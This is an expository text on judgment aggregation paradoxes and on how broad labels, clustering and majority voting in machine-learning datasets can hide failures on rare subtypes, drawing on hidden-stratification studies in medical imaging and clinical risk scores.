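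The discursive dilemma, named by the philosopher Philip Pettit, is broader than the doctrinal paradox. A group that takes a majority vote on every proposition may contradict itself even though each member is consistent. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) describes the doctrinal paradox as a conflict between methods, and the dilemma as a contradiction among the statements the group accepts. For example, the group may accept that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, that anyone who breaks a valid contract is liable, and that this defendant is not liable. The second description treats all propositions alike, so nobody has to decide which ones are premises. That makes a general theory easier to build, though Mongin concedes that it may oversimplify the law.

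The group doesn't have to vote on the propositions at the same time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide.

The same problem arises with numerical estimates. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's GDP estimate equals the product of their other two estimates. But the median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, implying a GDP of €3,090 billion when the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion.

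### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the fault isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group must judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each member is consistent and has an opinion on everything. Then no method of turning the members' opinions into group opinions can satisfy all six of these conditions:

| Condition | In plain words | A way out that gives it up |
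|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for every combination of consistent individual opinions | Rely on members having similar enough opinions, perhaps after discussion |
| Anonymity | It matters how many people hold an opinion, but not who they are | Let one person decide, such as a presiding judge |
| Systematicity | The same pattern of support gets the same result, whatever the proposition | Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion |
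| Completeness | The group accepts either each proposition or its negation | Accept only what a very large majority accepts, and leave the rest open |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation | Live with the contradiction |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted | Refuse to draw the conclusion |

The court's votes prove the theorem for three people. Two judges accept "valid contract", two accept "breach" and two accept "not liable". Anonymity and systematicity together require that propositions with equally many supporters get the same result, so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because the first two entail liability. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "liable", which entails the "valid contract" it didn't accept. The argument doesn't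 depend on majority voting, so it also rules out a two-thirds rule or any other rule that only counts supporters. For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, which keeps the three counts equal. For even groups, a tie between "liable" and "not liable" is enough.

List and Pettit consider the last two ways out unattractive, since a court that finds a defendant both liable and not liable doesn't know what to do next. Giving up completeness is easier to defend. If there are $k$ propositions, a group can avoid contradiction by accepting only those that more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support. If all $k$ propositions pass, fewer than $1/k$ of the members reject each one, so the members who reject at least one make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts all $k$ propositions, and since that member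 is consistent, so is the group.

This threshold can leave a court undecided. With three propositions, it is more than two thirds, so a court of three must be unanimous and decides nothing about this defendant. In the three-case example, which has four propositions, the judges would agree only that not all the cases are fine.

The conclusion-based procedure also avoids contradiction. List describes it as shrinking the agenda, because the court takes no collective position on the contract or the breach that its verdict could contradict.

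Systematicity is the hardest of the conditions to defend. Mongin remarks that it has little in its favor except that many voting rules satisfy it, and a court has an obvious reason to treat premises and conclusions differently. But dropping it helps less than one might hope. Later theorems replace it with independence, which requires only that the group's verdict on a proposition depend solely on the members' verdicts on that proposition. Independence stops whoever draws up the agenda from changing one verdict by adding or removing other questions. If the propositions have enough logical connections, and the group's verdicts must be complete, consistent and in line with any unanimous opinion, the only independent methods are dictatorships. The court's agenda has enough connections if the judges also vote on the legal rule itself.

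### Deciding by the premises or by the conclusion

When liability requires every premise to hold, a court that would hold a defendant liable under the conclusion-based procedure would also do so under the premise-based one, because a majority that accepts every premise is a majority for each. The premise-based procedure therefore produces more findings of liability, some right and some wrong.

Which procedure finds the truth more often depends on what the judges are good at. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, shows that if judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. List points out that judges can be right more than half the time about each premise but not about the conclusion. If both premises are true, a judge who is right about each 65% of the time will accept both only $0.65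 \times 0.65$, or about 42%, of the time. A very large court of such judges would almost always release liable defendants if it voted on the conclusion, and almost never if it voted on the premises.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, calculated the error rates for courts of realistic size. With 11 judges who are each right about a premise 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure finds 85% of liable defendants liable, and the conclusion-based procedure finds 47% liable. When one premise is true and the other false, the case most likely to mislead the court, the premise-based procedure wrongly finds liability 7% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 1.5%. With three judges, the same calculation gives 61% for the premise-based procedure and 49% for the conclusion-based procedure when the defendant is liable, and wrongful findings of 17% and 11% when only one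 premise is true.

In Alabert and Farré's model, the premise-based procedure always does better if both kinds of error are equally bad. If wrongly finding liability is worse, the better procedure depends on how much worse it is and how reliable the judges are. For 11 judges who are each right 75% of the time, the conclusion-based procedure does better only if wrongly finding liability is nearly 11 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. If they are right 60% of the time, it does better once that error is about two and a half times as bad.

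These are averages over many lawsuits. The choice is closer for the votes in the table. Suppose each premise was as likely to be true as false before the vote. In a 2 to 1 vote, two opposing judges cancel out, so the probability that the majority is right equals the reliability of the remaining judge. With 70% reliability, the chance that both premises are true is $0.7 \times 0.7$, or 49%, so the defendant is slightly more likely not to be liable. The premise-based verdict is more likely to be right than wrong only if the judges are right more than about 71% of the time. In the three-case example, the chance that all the cases are fine is $0.7^3$, or 34%, and the judges would need to be right more than about 79% of the time to justify the label.

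Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, found a similar pattern for committees that grant tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. The conclusion-based procedure can be right more often than the premise-based one if the committee is small, its members are unreliable and few candidates deserve tenure, because members who misjudge a candidate may still vote correctly. If a candidate teaches well but does poor research, a member who believes the opposite will still correctly vote no. If the committee must be right for the right reasons, the premise-based procedure is always better.

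According to List, a single overall accuracy figure may not be a fair measure. A medical test that always comes back negative is highly accurate for a rare disease but useless. The objection is a good one here because the procedures differ mainly in how many true conclusions they miss.

In other problems, the conclusion is easier to judge than the premises. List imagines experts deciding whether a space shuttle is safe. If a component is faulty, each expert has a better than even chance of realizing that something is wrong, but a less than even chance of identifying the component. A large panel that votes component by component will then probably clear them all, including the faulty one. The three-case example could easily describe such a panel, in which case the premise-based procedure would lead it to launch a shuttle that every expert considers unsafe.

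Nobody knows how often real groups face this choice. If opinions in a large group are random, each of two premises passes half the time, so both pass a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both premises, so a direct vote on the conclusion almost always fails. The two procedures therefore disagree in 25% of such groups. List calculates 12.5% under impartial anonymous culture, the other standard model of random opinion. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice.

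### Weak points of the premise-based procedure

A premise-based vote gives judges a reason to misreport their opinions. Judge 1 thinks that the contract was valid but that the defendant didn't break it, so an honest vote on the contract helps establish liability. If Judge 1 also claims to doubt the contract, the vote on its validity becomes 2 to 1 against, and the court reaches the verdict that Judge 1 considers correct. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that judges gain nothing by lying in the conclusion-based procedure.

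This problem is hard to avoid by choosing a different method. Suppose a method treats people equally, is neutral between rival sets of opinions and always gives a consistent answer. According to a theorem in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, if at least three issues constrain one another, any such method is open to manipulation on some issue. The theorem covers numerical estimates as well as yes-or-no votes. People may still not manipulate the result, because they may not know how others will vote or may care about being honest.

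The result can also depend on how finely someone divides the premises. Suppose a grant requires either publications or patents, and also either teaching or public outreach. Most of the committee may vote against the candidate on each of these four counts, even though most also think the candidate meets each of the two requirements. The candidate is then rejected if the committee votes on the four counts, but gets the grant if it votes on the two requirements. Bovens and Rabinowicz call the procedure unstable for this reason.

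### When majority voting is safe

Whether majority voting can produce a contradiction depends on the logical form of the rule that connects the propositions. Every logical rule can be written as a list of clauses that must all hold, where a clause is one or more literals joined by "or", and a literal is a proposition or its negation. Grandi's theorem in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* applies to an odd number of judges whose answers each obey the rule. It states that the majority's answers are guaranteed to obey the rule too exactly when the rule can be written using only clauses of at most two literals.

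A rule with two literals, such as "A or B", is harmless because the majority verdicts can break it only if some judge does. If a majority rejects A and a majority rejects B, the two majorities share at least one judge, who has rejected both. This argument fails for "A or B or C", because three majorities can overlap in pairs without any one person belonging to all three.

In the three-case example, every judge's answers obey the rule "not all three cases are fine". Written as a clause, this is "case 1 is not fine, or case 2 is not fine, or case 3 is not fine", which has three literals and is not equivalent to any list of shorter clauses. The theorem therefore implies that majority voting can break the rule, as it does in the table, where the majority passes all three cases.

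Grandi also interprets these votes as a budget problem. Each voter stays within a budget that can pay for only two of three projects, but the majority approves all three. If the budget could pay for only one project and every voter stayed within it, the majority would too, because that limit amounts to three two-literal clauses, each forbidding one pair of projects.

When the overall verdict is added as a fourth proposition, a majority may pass every case and reject the label "all fine", as here, but it will never accept the label and reject a case. This is because the rule that the group is "all fine" exactly when each case is fine breaks into four clauses, and only one of them can fail in a majority vote. Three have two literals each, such as "the group is not all fine, or case 1 is fine". The one that can fail has four: "the group is all fine, or case 1 is not fine, or case 2 is not fine,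 or case 3 is not fine".

*Paradoxes*, an introduction to these problems, gives an equivalent test that is often easier to use. The test is whether some set of three or more propositions is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one of them is left out. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" are such a set. So are the preferences in a voting cycle, where one majority prefers A to B, another B to C and a third C to A.

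### Judges who line up

An unsafe rule only makes a contradiction possible. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, describes a condition on the judges' opinions, called unidimensional alignment, that prevents it. The judges must be able to stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The single-switch condition for packages puts the issues in order, whereas this one puts the judges in order. For example, five judges might line up like this:

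| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breach? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Liable? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

With an odd number of judges, the middle judge is always in the majority, because everyone on at least one side of that judge gives the same verdict on any proposition. The majority's opinions are therefore the middle judge's opinions, which are consistent. With an even number, the group adopts whatever the middle two agree on and is tied on the rest.

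The judges in the original court can't be lined up so that every question splits the line into a yes side and a no side. A judge who is alone on a question would have to stand at an end. Judge 1 is alone in denying the breach, Judge 2 in doubting the contract, and Judge 3 in finding liability, so all three would need an end, and a line has only two. The three-case example fails for the same reason, since each judge is the only one to reject one of the cases.

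Alignment is sufficient for consistent majority verdicts, but not necessary. If two more judges joined the original court and accepted both premises, the votes would be 4 to 1 for each premise and 3 to 2 for liability, which is consistent. But the five judges still couldn't line up, because Judges 1 and 2 would have to stand at opposite ends, with everyone who finds liability between them.

Discussion might help judges see a dispute as a matter of more or less, so that they can be ordered from left to right. List cites some evidence that discussion has this effect on preferences, but says it won't always work if people start far enough apart. A panel looking for a fault also has no obvious reason to form such an order, since suspecting one component doesn't put an expert to the left or right of a colleague who suspects another.

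### What to record

A group can record only its overall verdict. This is often enough on what List calls the minimal liberal account, which holds that people should decide together only what they must act on and keep their reasons private. Legislators who all want to protect a habitat gain little by voting on why. If the official reason were respect for God's creation, an atheist who would otherwise have supported the policy might object. But when only the verdict is recorded, nobody can later check how the group reached it. "Not liable" might mean that all three judges doubted the contract, or that two of them each doubted a different premise.

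Recording the verdicts on the cases makes more checks possible if the record keeps each judge's row. Totals are not enough, because two yes votes out of three on every case could come from Judges A, B and C, none of whom accepts "all fine", or from a panel in which the same two judges approve everything. With the rows, a reader can apply both procedures and see whether the results differ, test whether the judges line up, and check that each judge's overall verdict follows from that judge's own premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz worry that tenure committee members who vote only on the conclusion may ignore teaching or bring in private concerns, which the rows would help expose.

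If judges give reasons for their verdicts, a reader can correct the record when the facts change. Suppose two inspectors reject the same component, one because it has a crack and the other because its safety certificate is missing. If the certificate turns up, a reader who has their reasons knows that only the second objection has been resolved, without having to ask both inspectors again. Public reasons also give people something specific to challenge, which is why supporters of deliberative democracy favor them. But reasons take time to write, and a group that votes on them exposes itself to the strategic voting described above.

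A group can record more than it publishes or uses to decide. The shuttle panel could vote on safety as a whole, announce only the result, and file each expert's verdict on each component. Engineers who read the file would see that each component had one objector, so they would know to inspect all three.

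## Labeling data by category or cluster

The shuttle experts can give a verdict on every component before anyone combines the results. People who build large datasets often don't judge each case separately, because they may have a million images or documents and only enough money for a few thousand careful judgments. Instead, they let one label cover many cases, usually in one of three ways.

When the labels are broad classes, a judge looks at every case but can choose only from a short list, such as "normal" and "abnormal". The judge can pick the wrong label much more often for some subtypes than for others. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays with only those two labels, a radiologist's later review found that 92% of the fractures had the label "abnormal", but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease did. A majority vote among several annotators wouldn't correct this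 if they all tend to overlook worn joints. A broad label can also be right for every case and still leave out a difference that matters. "Lung cancer", for example, covers tumors that look quite different from each other on a scan.

Software can also group similar cases into clusters. Someone then inspects a few members of each cluster and gives the whole cluster the label that fits those few. The misfit cases are uninspected members that resemble the others only in ways irrelevant to the label, such as having the same background in a photograph. If 5% of a large cluster are misfit cases, ten randomly chosen members will include none of them about 60% of the time.

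A language model can also write the labels by reading a sample from each cluster and giving the cluster a name, such as "complaints about late deliveries". People then don't have to think of the categories in advance. But the unread members may differ from the sample, and the name may be too broad or fit only the most striking members. Readers may also assume that the name fits nearly the whole cluster, as they do with generic statements.

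### How a good average hides a bad subtype

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 cases. Of these, 900 are ordinary, and the judge gets 855 (95%) of them right. The other 100 belong to a rare subtype, and the judge gets 50 of them right, no better than a coin toss. The judge's overall accuracy is 90.5%.

If a share $q$ of the cases belongs to the subtype, and the judge's accuracy is $a$ on ordinary cases and $b$ on the subtype, the overall accuracy is

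$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

Here $q$ is 0.1, so accuracy on the subtype counts for only a tenth of overall accuracy. A developer could raise accuracy on the ordinary cases from 95% to 96% while accuracy on the rare ones fell from 50% to 41%, and overall accuracy would not change. If the subtype made up only 1% of the cases, accuracies of 95% and 50% would give an overall accuracy of 94.55%, less than half a percentage point below the accuracy on ordinary cases.

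The mistakes are more informative than the average. The judge makes 95 mistakes, and 50 of them are in the rare subtype, so a tenth of the cases accounts for more than half of the mistakes. Someone who reads the mistakes could notice this if the subtype is recognizable.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its current name in machine learning, hidden stratification. It occurs when a class contains unrecognized subtypes that affect how well a model works. The researchers were especially worried about medicine, where serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so an average may hide the most harmful failures.

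"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" tests three methods of finding hidden subtypes. In schema completion, experts draw up a fuller list of subtypes and label the test cases with it. This is thorough but expensive, and it misses any subtype the experts didn't think of. In error auditing, a specialist looks for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is cheaper but depends on what the specialist notices. In algorithmic measurement, a computer groups similar cases and people inspect the groups with high error rates. This works only if the subtypes differ in the features the computer uses to compare cases.

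Their first test used CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. They trained a model on the broad classes alone. In the worst cases, its accuracy on a subclass was more than 30 points below its accuracy on the broad class. To see how much of this was due to chance, they shuffled the subclass labels within each class. Shuffling reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average, so about a third of the original variance would appear even in random groups.

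The researchers also used CIFAR-100 to create hidden stratification on purpose. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy fell from 69% to 65% on marine mammals, but from 78% to 64% on dolphins. When they gave a quarter of the mountain photographs a random broad label, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on mountains, but only from 87% to 82% on the broad class.

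The medical datasets had similar gaps. In the table, sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Images and task | Measure | Whole class | A subtype that does well | A subtype that suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide pelvic X-rays: hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Moderately displaced: 100% | Subtle: 90.0% |
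| MURA: any abnormality | AUC | 0.91 | Metal implants: 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |
| CXR-14 chest X-rays: collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain: 0.94 | Without a drain: 0.77 |

The hip result rests on few cases. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so 90% sensitivity means that the model missed about four.

The collapsed-lung result is the most alarming because the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger, than on those already being treated. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The model's reports of a collapsed lung were correct 90% of the time when the image showed a drain and 60% of the time when it didn't.

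Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe the performance gaps as "up to 20%" in one place and "over 20%" in another. The descriptions may differ because the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is 18% of the larger figure and 22% of the smaller.

They concluded that a model is likely to perform poorly on a subtype that is rare, often mislabeled or hard to see, or that lacks a feature, such as the drain, that the model has learned to use as a shortcut. Rare subtypes aren't always missed, however. Metal implants made up only 11% of the MURA abnormalities, but they are bright and obvious on an X-ray, and the model detected them better than any other subtype. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* similarly found that models reading mammograms were more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue has an abnormal structure, even after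 the analysis allowed for breast density, race and age. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that models trained with one label for a whole slide, such as "cancer present", may fail on rare or aggressive variants.

Simple clustering could have given a warning about the chest drains. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the collapsed-lung images, drains appeared in 84% of images in a low-error cluster and 17% in a high-error one. On MURA, the same method failed to separate degenerative disease, which made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

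### Recovering subtypes by clustering

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a method called GEORGE, which looks for the subtypes and then trains a model to do better on them. It first trains an ordinary neural network on the broad labels. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its features, before giving an answer. GEORGE compresses these features and uses them to cluster the images within each broad class. Standard clustering tended to miss small clusters, which are often the rare subtypes, so GEORGE first splits the data more finely and then discards splits that look spurious.

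The last step is to train a new model with the clusters standing in for the unknown subtypes. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over all images. GEORGE instead uses group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever cluster is doing worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_c \; \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \,\in\, c} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

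Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its broad label, $\ell$ the loss, and $n_c$ the number of images in cluster $c$.

Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect that clustering can find subtypes on which a model performs differently. If two subtypes had the same distribution of features, the model would have the same error rate on both, because its answer depends only on the features. A gap in performance therefore implies that the features separate the subtypes to some extent. But the separation may be too weak to produce pure clusters, and the results show that it often is.

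The tests used four datasets. In Waterbirds, 95% of the land birds and water birds appear on a matching background, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 6% of the blond faces are men. In a set of handwritten digits with 95% of the eights removed, the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9. ISIC contains real images of skin lesions, and 48% of the benign ones include a brightly colored patch that makes them easy to classify.

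GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subtype from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, but lowered overall accuracy by one or two points. It didn't help on ISIC. On average across the datasets, it reduced errors on the worst subtype by 22%, while group DRO with the true subtype labels reduced them by 51%.

The clusters also helped find problems. The ordinary model got 95.7% of CelebA right overall but only 56.7% in its worst cluster. That gap was a clear warning, though the true figure for the worst subtype was even lower. In 70% of the runs on ISIC, the clusters revealed a difference that the subtype labels hadn't recorded. Among benign images without a patch, one cluster consisted mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy (at least 77% of its images, against less than 7% in every other cluster). The model's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 on these harder lesions.

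The clusters would make poor labels, however. The one that best matched CelebA's blond men contained 88% of them, but they may have been as little as 14% of its members. Labeling the whole cluster "men" could therefore mislabel the other 86%, who were blond women. Such mistakes matter less in retraining, because giving extra weight to some ordinary cases does little harm. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a similar result from a single run on Waterbirds. Its method flagged about twice as many cases as the rare groups contained, but retraining still raised the worst group's accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%.

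Different features can make the clusters much purer. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered CelebA using features from a large model trained on other images, the matching cluster was 93% men, and accuracy on the worst subtype rose to 87.3%. But these features did worse than the original ones on the other datasets, so nobody could have known in advance which to use.

### Newer tests

Later methods have largely closed the gap on the artificial benchmarks. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares GEORGE with ExMap and with the paper's own method, neural classification trees. ExMap clusters maps of the image regions that a model relies on. A neural classification tree sends the images that the model gets wrong in one round of training to a "hard" branch, which gets its own classifier in the next round. The table gives accuracy on the worst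 subtype, except for ISIC, where it gives the AUC for lesions without a patch.

| Method | Uses true subtype labels? | Waterbirds | CelebA | Digits | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 63.3% | 40.3% | 93.9% | 0.922 |
| GEORGE | No | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 0.912 |
| ExMap | No | 92.5% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 0.923 |
| Classification trees | No | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 0.924 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 90.7% | 89.3% | 96.8% | 0.923 |

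Garg and colleagues copied many of these figures from earlier papers, including all of those for GEORGE, so small differences mean little, but the 30-point improvement over GEORGE on CelebA is too large to dismiss. On ISIC, the only dataset here with real medical images, no method did noticeably better than ordinary training, and neither did using the true subtype labels.

The trees don't produce pure groups either. The hard branch for blond faces captured 73% of the blond men in CelebA, but about 26% of the blond women also fell outside the easy branch. The training set has more than 16 blond women for every blond man, so the hard branch could contain up to 5,900 women and about 1,000 men.

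Comparisons of this sort can also overstate the performance of methods that are supposed to work without subtype labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used the true labels to choose the final version of every model, including those trained with such methods. When Sohoni and colleagues did the same with GEORGE on Waterbirds, its accuracy on the worst subtype rose from 76.2% to 83.8%. The choice of clustering algorithm matters less consistently. *AIA²* (2026), a study of text data, found that k-means, a standard algorithm, worked about as well as the study's preferred algorithm for classifying texts but clearly worse for picking out the names in them.

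It is harder to tell how well these methods work on real data because, as *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) points out, real data have no true labels for hidden groups. The most thorough attempt so far is a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, then used an algorithm to divide the 22,281 test images into 15 groups. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex, race and the angle of the X-ray.

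The algorithm looks much better at finding weaknesses largely because of one group, in which the model's accuracy was 61%. The algorithm clustered images partly by the model's own predictions, and in this group the model had predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone. About 61% of those patients had one. The figure therefore measures how often the model is right when it confidently predicts an enlarged heart, which is useful to know but doesn't identify a type of patient. Without that group, the accuracy range is 76% to 92%, barely wider than the range for the recorded facts.

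Some of the other groups are more convincing. In one that contained many overweight men, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Another contained many patients with pacemakers, and retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers (the average of its accuracy on healthy and enlarged hearts) from 70.0% to 73.2%. Bissoto and colleagues also added two artificial marks to a copy of the data, and the algorithm recovered all four combinations, though they had designed the marks to have a strong effect.

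They couldn't explain every group. Two groups of patients with support devices, such as tubes, had similar recorded characteristics, but the model's sensitivity differed between them by 24 points. A specialist would have to look at the images to find out why, and there might be no explanation. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a discovered group's error rate to exceed the overall rate by a set margin on data the model wasn't trained on. Some algorithms don't enforce this. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), one group an algorithm flagged as weak had a slightly lower error rate than the data as a whole.

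A developer who finds and fixes a model's poor performance on some groups may make it worse on others. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows mathematically that training a model to protect known groups gives no direct control over its performance on an omitted group, and that the model can perform worse on that group than it would after ordinary training.

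### Race categories in clinical risk scores

Sometimes finer labels already exist, and researchers can compare them directly with the broad ones. American hospitals often record race in a few broad categories, so Indian and Chinese patients both count as "Asian". *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses records of 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital where patients could choose a more specific description. The records include 26 finer groups within four broad ones (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White).

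Movva and colleagues tested two existing risk scores and three models of their own. The models predicted whether a patient would be hospitalized, whether the patient would die in the hospital or need intensive care within 12 hours, and whether the patient would return to the emergency department within three days of going home. They used four measures of performance for each outcome, which gave 12 comparisons. In nine of these, the models' performance varied more between granular groups within a broad category than between the broad categories, in some cases by more than a factor of two.

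For example, the model that predicted hospitalization did worse for Mexican and Colombian patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadorans. Brazilians, whom the study counted as White, got worse predictions than White patients overall on all three outcomes. A hospital that checked only the four broad categories would miss these differences.

Group size had no significant relationship with how well models predicted hospitalization or critical illness, even though a model sees fewer examples of small groups. The groups differed in how often the outcomes occurred, in their medical conditions, and in what those conditions implied. Records of Indian patients mentioned an underactive thyroid 2.9 times as often as those of other Asian patients. Even the urgency score that nurses gave on arrival predicted critical illness differently across granular groups within three of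 the four broad categories.

The finding that many granular groups differ from their broad category is solid, since Movva and colleagues corrected for the 312 comparisons they made. The nine-out-of-12 result is less secure. Estimates for small groups vary more by chance, which inflates the variation within categories. They checked for this by shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the granular ones, and the result held. But a few huge groups pull that average up to about 7,000 patients, while 14 of the 26 granular groups had fewer than 1,000.

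The study's measure also gives every granular group equal weight, however small. Of about 126,000 White patients, more than 117,000 gave no more specific description, so the overall figure for White patients is close to correct for most of them, though it may be badly wrong for the 820 Brazilians. The study covers one hospital, and the groups that do badly may well differ elsewhere.

### Names for clusters

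Categories such as "Brazilian" have names that people already understand, but clusters come without names and may not match anything people have a word for. According to *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025), the groups that earlier methods find often correspond to regions in a model's feature space rather than to concepts people would recognize. These groups still need names, and language models increasingly supply them.

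*VISLIX* (2025), a system for checking image models, uses language models to write free-form summaries of groups with many errors, because earlier automatic descriptions often missed the details of what went wrong. A more detailed description is easier to act on, but each added detail may be false of some members of the group.

The choice of features can also change the description of where a model fails. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their analysis with features from a model trained on medical images instead of a general one. The gaps in performance were about the same size, but the groups had different characteristics. With the general features, none of the 15 groups had a clear link to lung disease, but with the medical features, four did.

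Checking a cluster's name takes two percentages: the share of the cluster's members that the name fits, and the share of all fitting cases that are in the cluster. For the name "blond men", the clusters that Sohoni and colleagues found scored at least 14% on the first and 88% on the second with the original features, and 93% and 68% with the better ones. The name would be a safe label for members of the second cluster, but someone who used that cluster to find every blond man would miss about a third of them.

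A sensible name for the first cluster could also hide the blond men, who are the cases the cluster is useful for finding. If they made up 14% of it, a random sample of 20 members would contain about three men and 17 women, and a language model that read the sample would reasonably call the cluster "blond women". That name would fit 86% of the members but not the men.

### When broad labels do no harm

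A broad label is harmless if every subtype calls for the same action, and splitting it then only adds work. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think their MURA result probably has little clinical importance, because degenerative joint disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding and rarely leads to rapid complications. Yet the AUC for degenerative joint disease was 15 points below the AUC for the whole class, while the gap for collapsed lungs without drains was 10 points. The smaller gap is more dangerous because an untreated collapsed lung needs urgent attention and a treated one doesn't.

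Broad labels can also be enough for someone who needs only a total. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to hire may need to know how many X-rays are abnormal, but not which ones show fractures. For the total to be right, the number of abnormal X-rays labeled "normal" must roughly equal the number of normal ones labeled "abnormal". In MURA, degenerative disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, and 40% of those degenerative cases were labeled "normal". These mislabeled cases alone were about 17% of all abnormal cases, so a count based on the labels would be too low unless enough normal X-rays were labeled "abnormal" to make up for them.

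An overall figure can also become wrong when the mix of cases changes. The judge with 90.5% accuracy got 95% of the ordinary cases right and 50% of the rare ones. At a specialist clinic where 40% of cases were the rare subtype, the same judge would be right only 77% of the time.

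## Combining many judges into one answer or summary

A dataset builder who doesn't want to rely on one judge can ask several people about each case and use the answer that most of them give as the label. The dataset then usually leaves out the other answers.

### The case for majority voting

Suppose five judges each get a yes-or-no case right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

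$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

A majority vote of five mediocre judges is therefore right about 84% of the time. With three judges the figure is 78%, with eleven it is 92%, and with 25 it is about 98%. This effect, described by Condorcet's jury theorem, is useful to anyone who needs labels. The builder doesn't have to know which judges are good, because the others usually outvote a careless one.

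The 84% figure is for judges who are each 70% reliable on every case. Suppose instead that they are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the cases and 10% of the time on the rest, as might happen if nearly all of them overlook the same disease. Each judge still averages 70%. But the majority of five is right on 99% of the easy cases and 1% of the hard ones, or about 75% overall, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 75%.

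Judges may not be independent. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) report that annotators increasingly check machine-proposed labels and tend to accept plausible ones. If five annotators accept the same wrong label this way, their agreement is no better evidence than one annotator's answer.

### A minority with a different standard

Suppose nobody makes mistakes. In a large pool of judges, 60% consider a post offensive and 40% consider it hateful, and each would give the same answer if asked again. A random panel of five, deciding by majority vote, will label the post "offensive" 68% of the time. With 25 judges this rises to 85%, and with 101 to 98%. Adding judges shows more reliably which view is more common, but 40% of the pool still holds the other one.

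A dataset builder can't tell from the votes alone whether a 40% minority is mistaken or applying a different standard. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Pavlick and others that disagreement usually stays at the same level even when researchers collect many labels for a case.

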